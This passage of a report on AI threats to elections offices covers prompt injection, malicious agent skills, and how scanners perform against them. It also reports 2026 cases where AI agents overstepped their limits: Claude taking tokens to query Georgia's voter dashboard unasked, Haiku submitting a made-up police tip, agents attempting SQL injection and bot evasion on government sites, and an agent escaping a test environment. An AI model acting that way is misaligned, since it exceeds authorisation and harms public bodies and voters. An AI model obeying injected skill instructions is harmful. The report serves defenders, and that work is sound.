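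Prompt injections can also spread. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes Morris II, a demonstration in which a malicious email entered the knowledge base of an AI email assistant. The assistant then wrote new emails containing sensitive information and the same malicious instructions. If neighbouring counties used assistants like this, one malicious email could affect several offices.

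### Guidance for elections offices

CivAI's February 2026 guidance for elections officials, *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*, written with Arizona State University's Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory and The Elections Group, warns that outside documents could contain hidden instructions to steal voter information. It cites a Copilot flaw as an example. The guidance does not name the flaw and credits Microsoft with finding it, but the description matches a flaw that Aim Security reported.

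Vendors offer elections offices AI products that read registration forms and check eligibility across sets of records. According to CivAI, most of these use traditional machine learning, but some include agents that process paperwork. An office needs to know which kind it is buying, because an agent may carry out an instruction hidden in a document, while a program that only recognises handwriting will just transcribe it.

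CivAI advises offices to double-check AI output before making decisions, and to use "extreme caution" before letting an AI tool access systems and change data. It also recommends giving staff a secure tool, because they may otherwise use their own, and choosing government or corporate accounts over consumer ones. These accounts usually have better privacy terms but do not stop prompt injection. The Copilot flaw, for example, was in a product that Microsoft sells to organisations.

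In March, the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity, published its own assessment of the attacks. *Prompt Injections* (2026) calls them "likely an increasing threat" to these governments, partly because so many of them have adopted AI. Help Net Security reports that the assessment draws on a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers in US states and territories. Of these officers, 82 percent (about 42) said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier. The survey figures do not show what share of employees use AI or how many give it documents from the public.

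The Center for Internet Security says in *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) that its report includes real-world examples of attackers using prompt injection to steal data. However, Help Net Security describes several of the report's examples as proofs of concept (demonstrations by researchers). None of the examples Help Net Security recounts took place in an elections office or involved a government chatbot.

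CivAI's guidance does not report such a case either. There is good evidence that these systems are vulnerable, but no documented injection against an election office or a public body's chatbot. One could have gone unnoticed, because a summary that leaves out some of the replies looks like any other summary. To find out why replies were missing, an office would have to keep the original files and compare them with what the model wrote.

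### Commands already on the web

Web pages provide better evidence because researchers can search them in bulk. Google looked for known prompt injections in Common Crawl, the public archive that also contains pages from the Pravda network. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial hits were harmless pages, such as research papers and blog posts about prompt injection. A county that filters its mail for the same phrases could flag a resident who writes to ask whether its AI system is safe.

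Many of the real injections were pranks, such as instructions to make an AI assistant change its tone. Others were meant to add context to AI summaries, promote the site owner's business or keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and some to delete files on the user's computer. Google found little sophistication in these attacks and considered the file deletion unlikely to work. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could have started from a very low level. The archive also leaves out most social media.

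Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page for every 100,000 addresses. A few templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70 percent were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Some injections targeted customer-support agents and software that screens job applicants, which, like an elections office, have to accept text from strangers.

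Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 tests of whether 13 models would follow instructions in web pages. The highest compliance rate was 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. This is much lower than the rates in Gudiño-Rosero's experiment, where the texts were written for one specific task and any change of label counted as a success.

An 8 percent success rate is still a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each letter to Alder County had an independent 8 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

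1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%

Ten copies of the same letter would probably not give an attacker ten independent chances, since a model that doesn't follow the hidden instructions in the first copy is likely not to follow them in the rest. The attacker would have to vary the wording, which a language model can do in seconds.

The models followed fewer hidden instructions when they received the page with its structure intact, because the structure helps to show which text is visible on the page. Offices may lose this advantage when they convert letters and forms to plain text before a model reads them, because a sentence in invisible type then looks the same as the rest of the letter.

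## Malicious skills for AI agents

When an office installs a skill, its agent treats the skill author's instructions much like the office's own. A malicious author can exploit this to steal files or falsify documents. In tests from February 2026, agents carried out plainly harmful instructions in 8.5 to 68.3 percent of runs, depending on the model. The evidence comes from agents that write code and handle office documents, so the risk to elections offices is an inference. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven security incidents involving skills and describes none of them as affecting a public body.

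### What the agent reads, and when

A skill is a folder with one required text file, SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and further instructions. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Several dozen agent products now use it.

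Suppose a clerk in Alder County installs a skill that translates notices and formats forms. The agent loads it in stages:

1. At start-up, software puts the name and description of every installed skill into the agent's context.
2. When the clerk asks for a Spanish version of a notice, the model decides from the descriptions which skill fits and opens the rest of its SKILL.md.
3. If the instructions refer to another file, the agent opens it. If they call for a script, the agent runs it and receives the output, usually without ever reading the code.

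Loading skills this way saves space in the context, but it also gives an attacker several places to put something harmful.

| Part of the skill | When it takes effect | Possible harm in Alder County |
|---|---|---|
| Description | At start-up, even if the agent never uses the skill | A sentence presents sending files to an outside server as normal office procedure |
| Instructions | When the agent opens the skill for a task | An extra step changes the deadline in translated notices |
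| Bundled script | When the agent runs it | The script formats a form correctly and also sends a copy to a stranger |

A filter could treat every command in a letter or web page as suspicious, but a skill is supposed to contain commands. The filter would have to judge whether each one serves the skill's purpose, and often the only statement of that purpose is a description the attacker wrote.

Permissions do not reliably limit the damage. A skill's author can list the tools it needs, but the standard does not require software to enforce the list. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code enforces it, but the company's toolkit for building agents does not. The user's approval at installation also carries over to later sessions, even if the author has since changed the skill. Deleting a malicious skill may not end the problem, because the skill could already have added text to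 the instructions that the agent reads at every start-up.

### Obvious harm in Skill-Inject

In *SKILL-INJECT*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents follow malicious instructions in skills. They used 23 skills for work such as editing documents, handling payments and health care. They wrote 30 "obvious" injections, which no agent should carry out, such as deleting all of a user's files or encrypting them for ransom, and 41 "contextual" ones, which could be legitimate in some offices. They combined the injections with realistic user tasks to make 76 obvious and 126 contextual pairs.

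Each agent worked in an isolated copy of a computer, using software from its model's developer. A language model then checked the agent's output, files and command history to see whether the agent had done the user's task, the attacker's or both.

The results for obvious injections ranged from 8.5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. More capable models were not always safer. Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, did better than Sonnet 4.5 (46.3 percent) and Opus 4.5 (15.9 percent). But Haiku completed fewer of the users' own tasks in the contextual tests, so it may have been following fewer instructions of any kind.

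Moving an injection to a different line of the skill could change whether the attack succeeded. Schmotz and colleagues tried five positions and counted an attack as successful if any of them worked. GPT-5.2's success rate was 38.9 percent on this measure, compared with 18.3 percent for single attempts, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from somewhat different sets of injections. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested and may have different rates.

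### The same backup in two offices

One of the contextual injections adds a step to a skill for making presentations that has the agent send a copy of the file to an outside server as a backup after each change. Whether this is harmful depends on who is using the skill.

In a hypothetical Alder County, the parks department and the elections office install the same skill for formatting forms, which sends every finished file to a backup company. The parks department has a contract with the company and uses the skill on event flyers and blank permit applications, so an agent that skipped the upload would leave the department without its backup. The elections office has no such contract and uses the skill on completed registration forms with signatures and dates of birth. Its agent would be giving voters' private records to an outsider if it sent the files.

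To judge whether the backup is proper, the agent has to know about the contract and consider what is in the files, because the skill alone doesn't provide enough information. Schmotz and colleagues supplied this kind of knowledge as a policy in the agent's standing instructions. They ran each contextual injection without a policy, with a policy that permitted the action, and with one that forbade it. The table shows how often eight of the models carried out the injected instruction.

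| Model | Obvious harm | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, permitted | Contextual, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% |
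| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% |

The paper's main text gives higher rates for the tests without a policy, from 41 to 79 percent. The lower figures here come from its full results table and roughly match a three-model average that the paper reports separately.

A high rate is a security failure only when the policy forbids the action. When the policy permits it, the agent should comply. One way to measure whether an agent understands the difference is to subtract one rate from the other:

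policy gap = rate when permitted − rate when forbidden

An agent that always respected the policy would score 100 points. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini scored highest, at 29.5, and Opus scored −5.8. Opus often treated the permission as part of an attack, so it would have protected the elections office fairly well but left the parks department's files without a backup.

Forbidding the action lowered the average rate across all eleven models in the full results, from 42.5 percent without a policy to 30.3 percent with a ban. The test may underestimate how much a clear rule helps. In the backup example, the ban covered "unapproved destinations" without naming the server, so the agent had to work out that the rule applied. Every policy also had an introduction that described the actions below it as necessary, which is confusing when the policy is a ban.

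Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful code was in a script than when it was in the written instructions. The success rates were 71.8 and 53.8 percent for contextual attacks, and 62.8 and 53.7 percent for obvious ones. In many cases the agent ran the script without checking it.

An attacker who could also add a sentence to the description was even more successful. In tests on three models, a ban reduced the average rate from 46.8 to 26.1 percent, but with the added sentence the rate was 43.7 percent despite the ban. A reviewer who reads the long instructions but skims the description could therefore miss text that cancels most of a warning's benefit.

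### Competition from honest skills

A malicious skill can do little if the agent never chooses it. Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026) object in *Surviving the Router* that earlier tests assumed the agent had already selected the poisoned skill. In a large collection, a program called a router ranks skills by how well they match the task, so the poisoned skill has to outrank legitimate ones.

The researchers used a benchmark with 75 tasks and about 80,000 skills. They ranked each poisoned skill against a fixed sample of 2,000, which included the correct skills for the tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the poisoned skill ranked first and the agent then ran its harmful script. The planted documents in PoisonedRAG had to meet two similar conditions.

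SkillJect, an existing automated attack, ranked first for 11.0 percent of tasks and succeeded for 10.0 percent. Agents that had the skill ran the script about nine times in ten, so the main obstacle was outranking other skills. Najjar and colleagues then built an attack that also tried to improve the skill's ranking. It ranked first for 32.3 percent of tasks and succeeded for 22.0 percent. On new tasks of the same kinds, its success rate fell to 5.4 percent, and SkillJect's was almost zero.

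The SkillJect figures need some caution because, in several rows of the detailed results, its success rate is higher than the rate at which it ranked first, which is impossible under the paper's definition. The attacks may also have been easier in the sample of 2,000 than in the full pool, although adding 780 similar skills reduced the new attack's success only to 19.9 percent.

Document and office tasks were the most vulnerable group. The new attack ranked first for 91.7 percent of them and succeeded for 62.5 percent. But judging from the percentages, the group had only three tasks, so this is weak evidence that office work is especially exposed.

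Competition among skills protects agents that choose from a large collection by themselves. But if the Alder County clerk finds a translation skill on a public marketplace and installs it, the agent may have no other skill for the job. The attacker then has to persuade the clerk, rather than a router, to choose the skill, and the rates from Skill-Inject are the better guide to what happens after it is installed. Attackers already have ways to persuade people. In the ClawHavoc campaign of early 2026, they gave malicious skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts.

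### What public collections contain

According to Li and colleagues, a January 2026 survey of 42,447 public skills found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1 percent of them. The most common type was prompt injection, and the others were leaking data, gaining excessive permissions and relying on unsafe outside software.

A skill can be vulnerable without its author being malicious. A careless author might, for example, let a skill install the latest version of an outside program without checking it. Confirmed attacks are rarer than vulnerabilities. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the security company Snyk that found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on the marketplace ClawHub, or about 1.9 percent. A single campaign can raise that share quickly. In the ClawHavoc case, investigators attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub to twelve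 accounts.

A skill's popularity is a poor sign of its safety. In July 2026, a malicious skill on another marketplace, skills.sh, was installed more than 1.7 million times. It stole passwords and access keys from software developers' computers. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of being notified, but copies remained on other sites and on the computers of people who had installed it.

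Most known attackers seem to want money or access to computers. Guo and colleagues collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, and 81 percent came from two accounts. In 86.3 percent, the user or agent first had to install a fake program that the skill supposedly needed. Only 12 of the 703 mainly tried to control the agent itself, for example by changing its goals or putting false content in its answers. Judging by the skills found so far, an elections office is more likely to encounter a thief than someone trying to influence the vote.

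### How well screening works

Guo and colleagues also tested 12 versions of existing detection tools on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumably harmless ones. The malicious set consisted of the 703 real examples, 27 from the tools' own test files and 3,214 that a language model had written. The researchers ran each generated skill in isolation to confirm that it worked as an attack. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise malicious skills from the text of SKILL.md. They tested it on forms of attack absent from its training and, separately, on skills from unfamiliar sources.

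| Tool | Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full version | MalSkillBench | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | MalSkillBench | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | MalSkillBench | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| VirusTotal | MalSkillBench | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| SkillScreen, normal setting | Unfamiliar attacks | 95.6% | 3.3% |
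| SkillScreen, strict setting | Unfamiliar attacks | 99% | 22.6% |
| SkillScreen, strict setting | Unfamiliar sources | 99% | 50.5% |

The tools that catch most attacks also raise many false alarms, because harmless skills install programs, run commands and ask for passwords too. The examples labeled harmless in MalSkillBench were among ClawHub's most downloaded skills, but popular skills have turned out to be malicious before, so a few of the alarms may have been correct.

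False alarms are a bigger problem when few skills are malicious. If a share π of skills is malicious, and a tool catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

P(malicious | flagged) = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

With Snyk's 1.9 percent for π and the Sentry scanner's results for r and f, this comes to about 7.6 percent, so only one flagged skill in 13 would be malicious. Alder County could manage this, since someone could read the two or three skills the office is considering. A marketplace that receives 500 new skills a day would have to check about 124 of them by hand.

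VirusTotal's detection rate depends heavily on which malicious skills it is tested on. It caught 87.9 percent of the real ones but only 21.6 percent overall, because most of the real ones deliver known malware, which it recognises well. An office that saw only the higher figure would overestimate how well the tool handles other attacks.

Some tools are weakest at detecting skills that put false or biased content into a document, an attack that matters a great deal to an elections office. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8 percent of these skills, and Cisco's scanner caught 32.1 percent. The Sentry scanner caught more than 91 percent of every type of malicious skill. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest tool "collapses" on prompt injection, but in the paper's own results the Sentry scanner caught 97.6 percent of those attacks.

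SkillScreen reads only SKILL.md, so it cannot find harm that appears only in a script. It may also rely heavily on how a skill looks. In one test group, 90 harmless and 90 malicious skills differed only in their commands. For example, a harmless skill might check disk space while a malicious one deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 180. The general-purpose model GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones, but it caught only 72.1 percent of malicious skills in the test on unfamiliar attacks. Huang and colleagues suggest training on harmless skills from more sources, which should reduce false alarms.

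A scan at installation cannot detect harm introduced later. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files contained nothing malicious but whose instructions sent the agent to a web page the researchers controlled. After the skill had passed review and every scanner applied to it, they put new instructions on that page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, many of which belonged to designers and marketers. Li and colleagues report that the same researchers found that 17,822 of 142,836 public skills, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that could change in this way.

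### Translating notices and formatting forms

A malicious translation skill could falsify an elections office's notices, even though the notices are public and there is little to steal from them. For example, the skill could contain an instruction that changes a deadline from October 27 to November 2 whenever the agent writes in Spanish. A clerk who doesn't read Spanish might check only the layout and publish the notice. Residents, and any chatbot that retrieved the page, would then get the false deadline from the county itself. Many defences against planted web pages favour official sources, so they would make this error more convincing.

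A skill for formatting forms creates a different risk because the files themselves may be private. In December 2025, the security company Cato CTRL demonstrated an image-conversion skill with a bundled script that also downloaded and ran ransomware, which locks a user's files until the victim pays. The agent received normal output and could not see what else the script had done. A form-formatting skill could hide an attack in the same way, and checking that the form looks right would not reveal the theft or damage.

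The harm either skill could do depends on what the agent can access. The agents in Skill-Inject could run commands and change files, as coding agents normally can. An assistant that only returns a draft translation could still get a date wrong, but it could not copy the voter register. Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating every outside skill as untrusted, giving it only the access it needs and requiring authorisation for actions that affect anything outside the system. Alder County could also have a Spanish speaker compare every date, place and requirement in a notice with the English original before publication, which would catch both malicious changes and ordinary translation errors.

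## AI agents that probed government and election systems in 2026

An AI agent can overstep its authority even when no attacker has given it a false document, a hidden command or a malicious skill. In 2026, agents did this on the websites of public bodies in several countries, usually while looking up facts. No published account of these cases identifies an outside manipulator. In the best-documented cases, the agents reached only public data, but sometimes weeks or months passed before anyone told the agency.

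### Georgia's election data

On October 25, Axios reported that Anthropic's Claude had accessed voter data on a Georgia state website without human authorisation. Anthropic and the Georgia Secretary of State's office confirmed the access. According to CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*, they also agreed that Claude had not entered the voter registration system. Anthropic said Claude had retrieved only totals, not individual voters' records, and had changed nothing.

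In a statement in Scripps News' *An AI model accessed voter data in Georgia*, Anthropic said it was using the model internally for a statistics project that required public data. It said the model found from an archived copy of the agency's website that a public dashboard gives every visitor an access token, a digital credential that lets software request data. Without being asked, the model then requested a token and queried the dashboard. The model was probably Claude Mythos 5. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (2026) connects the incident with an Anthropic report of October 9, which describes Mythos 5 doing the same thing on an unnamed agency's site.

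Anthropic first described the setting differently. Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the access happened "in a training run". The setting matters because training can repeat a task many times and may reward a correct answer however the model obtained it, whereas a researcher's project is closer to how customers use Claude.

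The company and the state also disagreed about whether the data were free. Anthropic said that the dashboard held information "normally available for a fee". On October 26, the Secretary of State's office said Anthropic had confirmed that the agent did not bypass a paywall and that the data came from the state's free Data Hub, according to Outlook India's *Claude AI, Georgia Voter Data and the 2026 US Midterms Paywall Dispute*. Part of the disagreement may arise because Georgia charges for voter records from which anyone can calculate totals, but also publishes some totals itself. In April, for example, the Georgia Secretary of State's *Secretary Raffensperger Unveils New Voter Data Tool to Enhance Election Transparency* (2026) announced that the hub would show turnout by party. The state has not said exactly which datasets Claude queried, so the question remains open.

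A spokesperson for the state of Georgia saw "zero reason to make any changes to our public facing website", but Anthropic introduced measures to block such actions. Both responses make sense. Georgia was judging the harm to its own site, which gave out nothing secret, while Anthropic had to consider that an agent might do the same on a site where it could do more harm.

### Late discovery and a false police tip

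Officials have not said when Claude queried the dashboard. Mythos 5 came out in June, but Anthropic could have used it internally before then. The company began reviewing transcripts, the saved records of what its models had read and done, in July, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The review followed OpenAI's admission that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The White House said that in late September Anthropic discovered the incidents described in its October 9 report, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

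Anthropic contacted Georgia on October 8, and state investigators confirmed the same day that the agent had gathered only public data, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Gov. Kemp reasserts confidence in voting security after AI review*. Anthropic's report the next day did not name the state. Most voters could not have learned of Georgia's involvement until October 25, nine days before the election. By then, news outlets were reporting that an AI system had bypassed a paywall to reach voter data, and Governor Brian Kemp had to explain that voting machines are not connected to the internet. An unnamed source told Axios that federal officials had urged Georgia to disclose the incident sooner, but nobody has confirmed this.

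In another case from Anthropic's report, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on random web pages on July 18 when it came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It submitted a tip through the page's form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, 72 days later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police had flagged the tip as spam but called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

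Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in anywhere or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to persistence, in which a model that could not finish a task as given worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. When asked to identify the place in a photograph, Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and queried the map's server directly. Another model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

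Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The company now says a researcher was using Claude for a project when the Georgia incident happened. If so, the cutoff would not have prevented it. Anthropic's new restrictions on the tool that fetches web pages are more relevant, as is software that automatically detects and blocks such behaviour.

### Eight numbers and 200,000 requests

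*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research nonprofit Transluce, describes a far busier set of agents. On June 17, they sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site with civil rights data on schools. They were apparently trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark of difficult web searches. The question was which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of racial harassment or bullying in 2017–18.

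The answer requires eight figures, two for each state. That is 25,000 requests per figure, so probably either many agents attempted the question or a smaller number tried it repeatedly.

One request included a basic SQL injection, adding a condition that is always true, which could make a badly built site ignore its own filters. The attempt failed. In the preceding 40 seconds, the agents had sent invalid state codes, including a negative number and a blank. A programmer might do this to learn how an unfamiliar database handles errors, but Cable and colleagues call the purpose unclear. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* reports that the agents turned to the injection after security measures had blocked them. Cable and colleagues do not mention any such blocking in their account of the Education case.

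On May 28 and June 9, agents also sent 899 requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada, apparently looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests carried attacks, including SQL injections and attempts to turn on a debugging mode, according to Khaama Press' *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say*. These attacks too seem to have failed, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security found no indication that anyone had compromised government systems.

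Other agents tried to get data from sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and at least five states, using methods short of hacking. They guessed the names of downloadable files, got around barriers against bots and used throwaway email addresses. One tried to pull Census Bureau data with access keys that someone else had left exposed. Cable and colleagues say the agents were looking for public data, although TechRadar describes them as looking for private information. Cable's group found no case in which an agent obtained non-public data, but its evidence covers only traffic recorded by two web services, so it cannot rule out successful intrusions by other routes.

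TechRadar reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, where it apparently reached internal infrastructure and wrote files. If so, it went further than Claude did in Georgia.

### Who sent the requests

More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education site carried a tag beginning with "oai", which is the best clue to who ran the agents there. Of the tagged requests, 99.6 percent used the codes needed for the DeepSearchQA question. The tag points to OpenAI, but it appears in only about 5 percent of the traffic, and anyone can add such a tag to a web address.

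OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents interacted in unexpected ways with several US government sites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It said it found no evidence that they had reached non-public information. This acknowledgment makes it more plausible that OpenAI's agents also visited the Education site. The evidence linking them to the Canadian requests is weaker. It rests on similar methods and timing, and Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute those requests to OpenAI. OpenAI said it was looking into the reports.

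The agents were harder to identify because they sent requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves pages on demand. The Education Department's server would therefore have recorded the archive as its visitor. Cable and colleagues could reconstruct the activity because the archive had kept copies of what it fetched. If the agents had connected directly, only the department and the agents' owner would have had records.

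### The same request from a redirected agent

Suppose a journalist asks an AI agent for turnout in each precinct of Alder County, but the county's dashboard shows only the countywide total. The agent finds the address the dashboard loads its data from and alters the request to try to get the precinct file. The task is harmless, but neither the journalist nor the county has approved the agent's method.

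Now suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a forum post, and the journalist's agent follows it, fetching the precinct file and sending it to a stranger. The county's server receives exactly the same request as before. Its log typically contains the time, the visitor's network address, the page requested and whatever name the visiting software supplies, but not the text the agent read beforehand. The log would not show the file going to the stranger either, because the agent would send it from its own computer.

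In terms of probability, the request changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(request | redirected) / P(request | not redirected)

If both agents would send the same request, the fraction equals 1, and the county learns nothing about the cause from it. A longer series of requests can help, as the codes for four states did in the Education case, but an attacker could imitate a benchmark question to look harmless.

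The agent's transcript is much better evidence. If it contains a stranger's instruction shortly before the forbidden step, someone probably redirected the agent. But a transcript can still leave doubt. Claude learned about Georgia's tokens from an archived web page that described how the site worked and gave no command. An attacker could publish a similar description, hoping that agents would act on it. To rule this out, an investigator would also have to find out who wrote the page and why.

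The county can refuse a request that no visitor should be able to make, whatever its cause, but it needs to know the cause before it tells voters that someone attacked its website. Blaming a foreign power for an AI agent's failed attempt at a benchmark question could alarm voters in the last week of a campaign, and dismissing a real attack as the work of a clumsy research agent would be worse.

### Elections offices as owners of websites

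An office may rely on visitors not knowing where to look. For example, Alder County might test its results page in October by uploading a file of invented vote totals without linking to it. Few people would find the file, but an agent that guesses file names might, and it could then present the totals as early results to a user who had only asked who was winning. The voter would get false information from an official address, even though nobody had planted anything or broken into the site.

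Agents can also cause harm by submitting false information through online forms. The Philadelphia police could treat an invented tip as spam, but an elections office cannot discard mail-ballot requests as easily, because most come from real voters. If an agent practised on the live form and entered a real resident's name, staff would have to check whether the resident had sent the request. A few such requests would waste staff time, and several hundred just before the October 27 deadline could delay genuine ones.

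Heavy traffic can do harm even without an attack. A day with 200,000 requests averages about 139 a minute. The Education Department saw no effect on its services, but a county's server may be much smaller. Library and Archives Canada's *Technical strain affecting our search tools* attributes timeouts and error messages to bots that sometimes visit hundreds of times a minute. At that rate, the 899 requests in Transluce's data would be a few minutes of normal bot traffic, and staff could easily miss the 13 attacks among them.

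Blocking every AI system would reduce the traffic, but it would also keep chatbots from reading the county's notices and so widen the data voids that propagandists fill. Limiting what the server returns and how often would be more precise, because chatbots could still read the page with the deadline.

An office may also have to investigate long after the event, as three of the 2026 cases suggest.

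| Case | Agent's action | Discovery | Notice to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia dashboard | Date not public | Late September | October 8 |
| Philadelphia police form | July 18 | September 28 | By October 9 |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | By September 25 | September 25 |

The Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties, but companies can report only what they have found. Outside researchers notified the Education Department 100 days after the requests. If Alder County deleted its server logs after 30 days, it would have no records of its own to check a report that came that late.

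## Defences that suit elections and public information

An elections office can decide what its own AI systems read, what they may do and who approves the result, even though it cannot control what strangers publish. AI companies can make the same decisions for their chatbots. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from laboratories or general security practice, not from elections offices.

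### What each system must get right

A wrong date in a chatbot's answer and an unauthorised change to a voter's record need different safeguards. The table lists reasonable safeguards for four common settings.

| Setting | Must never happen | What the system may refuse | Who signs off |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot asked about voting | It states a wrong date, place or requirement as settled, or an unconfirmed accusation as fact | A date it cannot confirm, or advice on whom to vote for | The AI company approves the sources; election officials decide what the voting rules are |
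| Official chatbot | It announces a rule that the office has not approved | Anything outside the approved material, including questions about candidates | A named election official approves every entry |
| Agent inside an elections office | It changes a voter's record, sends out private data or publishes a notice without approval | Any request that does not match a permitted task | An authorised employee approves each change, and a second person approves bulk changes |
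| Agent that monitors falsehoods or attacks | It issues a false alarm in the office's name or shuts voters out of an official service | A verdict on a claim that nobody has checked | A communications officer approves statements, and a security officer approves blocks |

The county's own chatbot should have the narrowest scope, because residents and other chatbots will treat its answers as official. A general chatbot must cover far more subjects but can still decline to recommend a candidate. Erikson reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned voters against taking voting advice from chatbots after popular ones heavily over-recommended two of 15 parties. Erikson also notes that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot give such advice but then suggest a party. A company therefore has to test whether its chatbot actually refuses.

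The monitoring agent reads hostile material all day, so it is the most likely of the four to meet a hidden instruction. It needs no access to voter records. Schlichtkrull, who described attacks by content, suggests that agents first choose which claims are worth checking and then look them up in a database of earlier fact-checks. That would help with recurring rumours about voting machines but not with a new accusation, which the agent should pass to a person as unconfirmed.

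Many offices lack the staff for these approvals. Nearly half of American election offices have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a third have none, according to the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023). An office with one employee could ask a neighbouring county or the state to provide the second approval. Florida, Michigan and several other states already send cybersecurity specialists to help local offices, and these specialists could also review an agent's permissions. If nobody can check an agent's work, the office should not give it permission to change anything.

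### Controlling what the system reads

An office can restrict its official chatbot to answering from a closed collection of documents it has approved. The chatbot then cannot retrieve an outsider's page, however well the page matches the question. This protects better than relying on the model to recognise a false page, but the collection itself may contain wrong or outdated pages. Alder County's leftover page from 2024, for example, is official and would pass any test based on who published it.

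Each entry therefore needs dates as well as a source. Alder County's might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Last day to request a mail ballot |
| Value | October 27, 2026 |
| Applies to | General election of November 3, 2026 |
| Basis | State rule: seventh day before the election |
| Approved by | County clerk, September 1, 2026 |
| Expires | End of October 27, 2026 |

Ordinary software can insert the date into a prepared sentence, so the model only has to work out what the resident is asking. The model can still choose the wrong entry, for example by confusing the deadline for requesting a ballot with the deadline for returning it. After an entry's expiry date, the software stops using it until someone renews or replaces it.

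New documents should stay where the assistant cannot search them until someone other than the submitter has reviewed them. The reviewer compares each document with the current entries, looks for invisible text and confirms any changed date by calling a phone number the office already has, because a number printed on a forged notice would lead to the forger. A small office may not be able to review every file, but it can start with the few dozen facts about an election that could make someone lose their vote if they were wrong.

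A general chatbot cannot rely on a closed collection alone, because people ask about too many subjects. For questions about voting procedure, supplied election data comes close to a closed collection. On other subjects, the chatbot has to decide which of several conflicting pages to use.

### Answering from each passage separately

A chatbot normally puts all the retrieved passages into one context, where a single planted passage can affect how the model reads the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a method that prevents this by having the model answer from each passage, or small group of passages, separately. Software then combines the answers. A hidden command can corrupt the answer from its own passage or group, but the model never sees that command when it reads the others.

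The simplest way to combine the answers is to require a strict majority. Suppose there are five independent passages, each of which produces the right date 90 percent of the time. If an attacker has planted m of them, the chance that at least three of the five answers are right is

P(right majority) = Σ C(5 − m, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1⁵⁻ᵐ⁻ⁱ, for i from 3 to 5 − m

Here C(5 − m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the honest passages.

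| Planted passages | Honest passages that must be right | Chance of a right majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 3 of 5 | 99.1% |
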